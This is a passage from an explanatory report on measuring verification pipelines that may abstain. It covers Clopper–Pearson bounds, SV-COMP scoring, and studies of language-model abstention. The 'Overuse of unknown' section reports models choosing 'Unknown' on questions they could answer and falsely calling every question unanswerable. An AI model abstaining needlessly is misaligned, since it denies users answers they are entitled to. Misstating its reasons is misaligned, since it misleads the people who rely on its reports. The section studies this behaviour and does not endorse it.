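CovCal instead limits its selective risk, the error rate among the answers it accepts. It counts errors on a calibration set of problems with known answers and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still have a 5 percent chance of occurring. With m accepted answers and no errors, the bound U satisfies

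(1 − U)ᵐ = 0.05.

For m = 19 it is 14.6 percent, and for m = 18 it is 15.3 percent. To show that selective risk is at most 15 percent, the target in the main experiment, CovCal therefore needs at least 19 accepted answers without an error. (The rule of three is an approximation to this formula.) With one error among 35 accepted answers, the equation becomes

(1 − U)³⁵ + 35U(1 − U)³⁴ = 0.05,

and U is about 12.9 percent.

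This calculation is valid for thresholds chosen in advance. CovCal can choose among 125 combinations of thresholds, and the one it picks may have the fewest errors by chance. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by 125. On one split of the data, this raised the bound for one error in 35 to 25.7 percent, well above the target. Even with no errors, CovCal would need 49 accepted answers instead of 19 to meet the target. The other remedy avoids the correction by choosing the thresholds on a separate development set and testing only that choice on the calibration set.

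Bourigault and colleagues randomly divided the same problems 20 times. CovCal never met the target with the correction, so it accepted nothing. With the separate development set, it met the target in 12 of the 20 divisions, accepting about 21 percent of the test problems with 93 percent accuracy. The guarantee assumes that future problems resemble the calibration set, and it does not apply to answers that a fallback method supplies when CovCal abstains.

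Replacing the translator with Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model specialised in Lean proofs, raised the share of problems with a proof from 28 to 79 percent. CovCal then met the target in 17 of the 20 divisions even with the correction, accepting about 48 percent of the test problems with 98 percent accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter version produced proofs for 64 percent of the problems, and CovCal met the target in 13 divisions.

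The status counts suggest that the better translator also led to more proofs for wrong answers. Lean proved statements for 493 answers to about 299 problems. Each problem has one correct answer, so at least 194 of the proved answers (39 percent) were wrong, unless the program failed to recognise two forms of the same answer. With the original translator, Lean proved statements for 140 answers to 105 problems, so at least 25 percent were wrong. CovCal excludes many of these wrong answers by accepting neither answer when two are proved for the same problem, but a pipeline that accepted any proved answer would let them through.

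### Scoring that rewards an honest "unknown"

A developer whose tool abstains may lose to one whose tool guesses. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "unknown", guessing never costs anything. The annual Competition on Software Verification, which tests whether tools can determine that programs have properties such as never misusing memory, scores answers differently. SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* gives these rules:

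| Answer | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "true" (the program has the property) | +2 | −32 |
| "false" (the program violates it) | +1 | −16 |
| "unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A crash, a timeout or running out of memory counts as "unknown". If a tool is correct with probability q, answering "true" earns 2q − 32(1 − q) points on average, which is positive when q exceeds 32/34, or about 94.1 percent. Answering "false" earns q − 16(1 − q) on average, which gives the same threshold. At 95 percent confidence, answering "true" gains 0.3 points on average, and at 90 percent it loses 1.4. In general, if a correct answer earns R points and a wrong one loses L, a tool should answer when its confidence exceeds L/(R + L). A developer can choose L to match the harm of a wrong verdict.

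For many kinds of task, the rules also award points for a correct answer only if the tool supplies a witness, which is evidence for its answer such as a path to the error, and a separate program confirms it.

*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives results for 36,402 tasks on C programs. The two highest-scoring tools left many tasks undecided but were very rarely wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in that report.

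| | UAutomizer | CPAchecker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and credited | 16,550 | 21,632 |
| Correct but unconfirmed | 736 | 930 |
| False alarms | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong proofs | 3 | 0 |
| Coverage | 48% | 62% |
| Selective risk | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Overall score | 31,472 | 27,979 |

CPAchecker reached more verdicts and made fewer mistakes, but UAutomizer won on overall score. That score weights all categories equally, regardless of size, and UAutomizer did much better in some of the smaller ones, such as checking whether a program always stops. Someone choosing a tool would learn more from the separate counts than from the score.

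### Overuse of "unknown"

Language models may abstain for reasons that have little to do with how likely they are to be wrong. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 logic questions whose answers were all either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third option. They have since updated the paper with newer models.

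| | Without "Unknown" | With "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 65% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 79% | 60% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 79% | 91% |

Coverage can fall much further than this average. GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69 percent of the questions in one of the two datasets. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

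Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have answered many of these questions. When they removed the option to abstain and asked again, the models were right on about 66 percent of the questions on which they had abstained. But guessing between true and false would get 50 percent right, and a model that could solve a third of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 67 percent, so many of the abstentions may have been justified. The rise in accuracy from 79 to 91 percent among answered questions also shows that the models mostly abstained on harder ones. Under SV-COMP's rules, a model with a 66 percent chance of being right should abstain.

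A stronger reason for concern is that how often the models abstained varied with the kind of question. GPT-5.4-nano answered 84 percent of one set of true-or-false questions correctly without the extra option, and abstained on 22 percent when it had the option. It abstained on only 6 percent of a set of four-option logic questions, although it had answered just 51 percent of them correctly without the option. A pipeline therefore cannot assume that "unknown" corresponds to the same level of confidence for every kind of question.

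The models' explanations for abstaining were also unreliable. In 95 to 100 percent of cases, they gave the question being unanswerable as the reason, although every question had a definite answer. Where possible, the reason in a verdict record should therefore come from the programs that ran the checks. Asking the same model again helps little, since it abstained on all three further attempts for 66 percent of these questions. A pipeline could instead ask once with the option to abstain and once without it, and store both replies. The forced answer would be weak evidence, but a later check could test it.

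### Abstentions with a good reason

Some abstentions do reflect missing evidence. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge each option in medical exam questions as true, false or unknown. The models abstained on at most 2.1 percent of the options when they could use everything they knew. When they had to rely on a supplied chain of reasoning, GPT-5.5 abstained on 3.2 percent and DeepSeek-R1 on 3.6 percent. A good checker should abstain if the supplied reasoning does not cover an option.

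The models' stated confidence was also lower when they abstained, but this is limited evidence because the same model produced both the confidence and the abstention. In one test of GPT-5.5, a correct judgement had higher confidence than an incorrect one in about 69 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Ranjan and colleagues then used abstention to trigger a second check. If the model answered "unknown" for any option, the system looked up that option in SNOMED CT, a standard collection of medical terms, and the model judged all the options again. GPT-5.5's accuracy on one dataset rose from 92.0 to 96.2 percent for individual options and from 82.9 to 92.5 percent for whole questions. Some of the improvement may come from options the model had already judged in the first round, since the second round covered those too.

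### Measures to publish together

A developer can make any single measure look good. A checker that answers only on the easiest claims will have very low selective risk, and one that always answers has full coverage. Suppose a pipeline checks 1,000 claims, and a careful review finds that 800 are true:

| | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 560 | 8 | 232 |
| False claims | 12 | 120 | 68 |

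Its developer could publish four measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of claims with a verdict, here 700 of 1,000, or 70 percent.
- **Selective risk** is the share of verdicts that are wrong, here 20 of 700, or 2.9 percent. The Clopper–Pearson bound is about 4.1 percent.
- **The false rejection rate** is 8 of 800, or 1 percent, if only refuted claims count as rejected, but 240 of 800, or 30 percent, if the pipeline also rejects undecided claims.
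- **Reasons for non-decision** are counts of what happened to the 300 undecided claims.

The developer should report the two false rejection rates together, because the first describes the checker and the second what users experience. Selective risk combines two kinds of mistake, so the developer should report wrong proofs (12) and wrong refutations (8) separately, as SV-COMP does.

The reasons claims were left undecided show where improvement is possible. If 200 of the 300 undecided claims had no usable translation, 70 timed out, the prover gave up on 20 and crashes stopped the other 10 checks, a faster prover could settle at most 70 claims, while a better translator might settle many more.

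All four measures should also be available for each kind and difficulty of claim. In the experiment by Bourigault and colleagues, average proved coverage fell from 44 percent on the easiest problems to 16 percent on the hardest. A low selective risk from a pipeline with that pattern could describe mostly easy claims.
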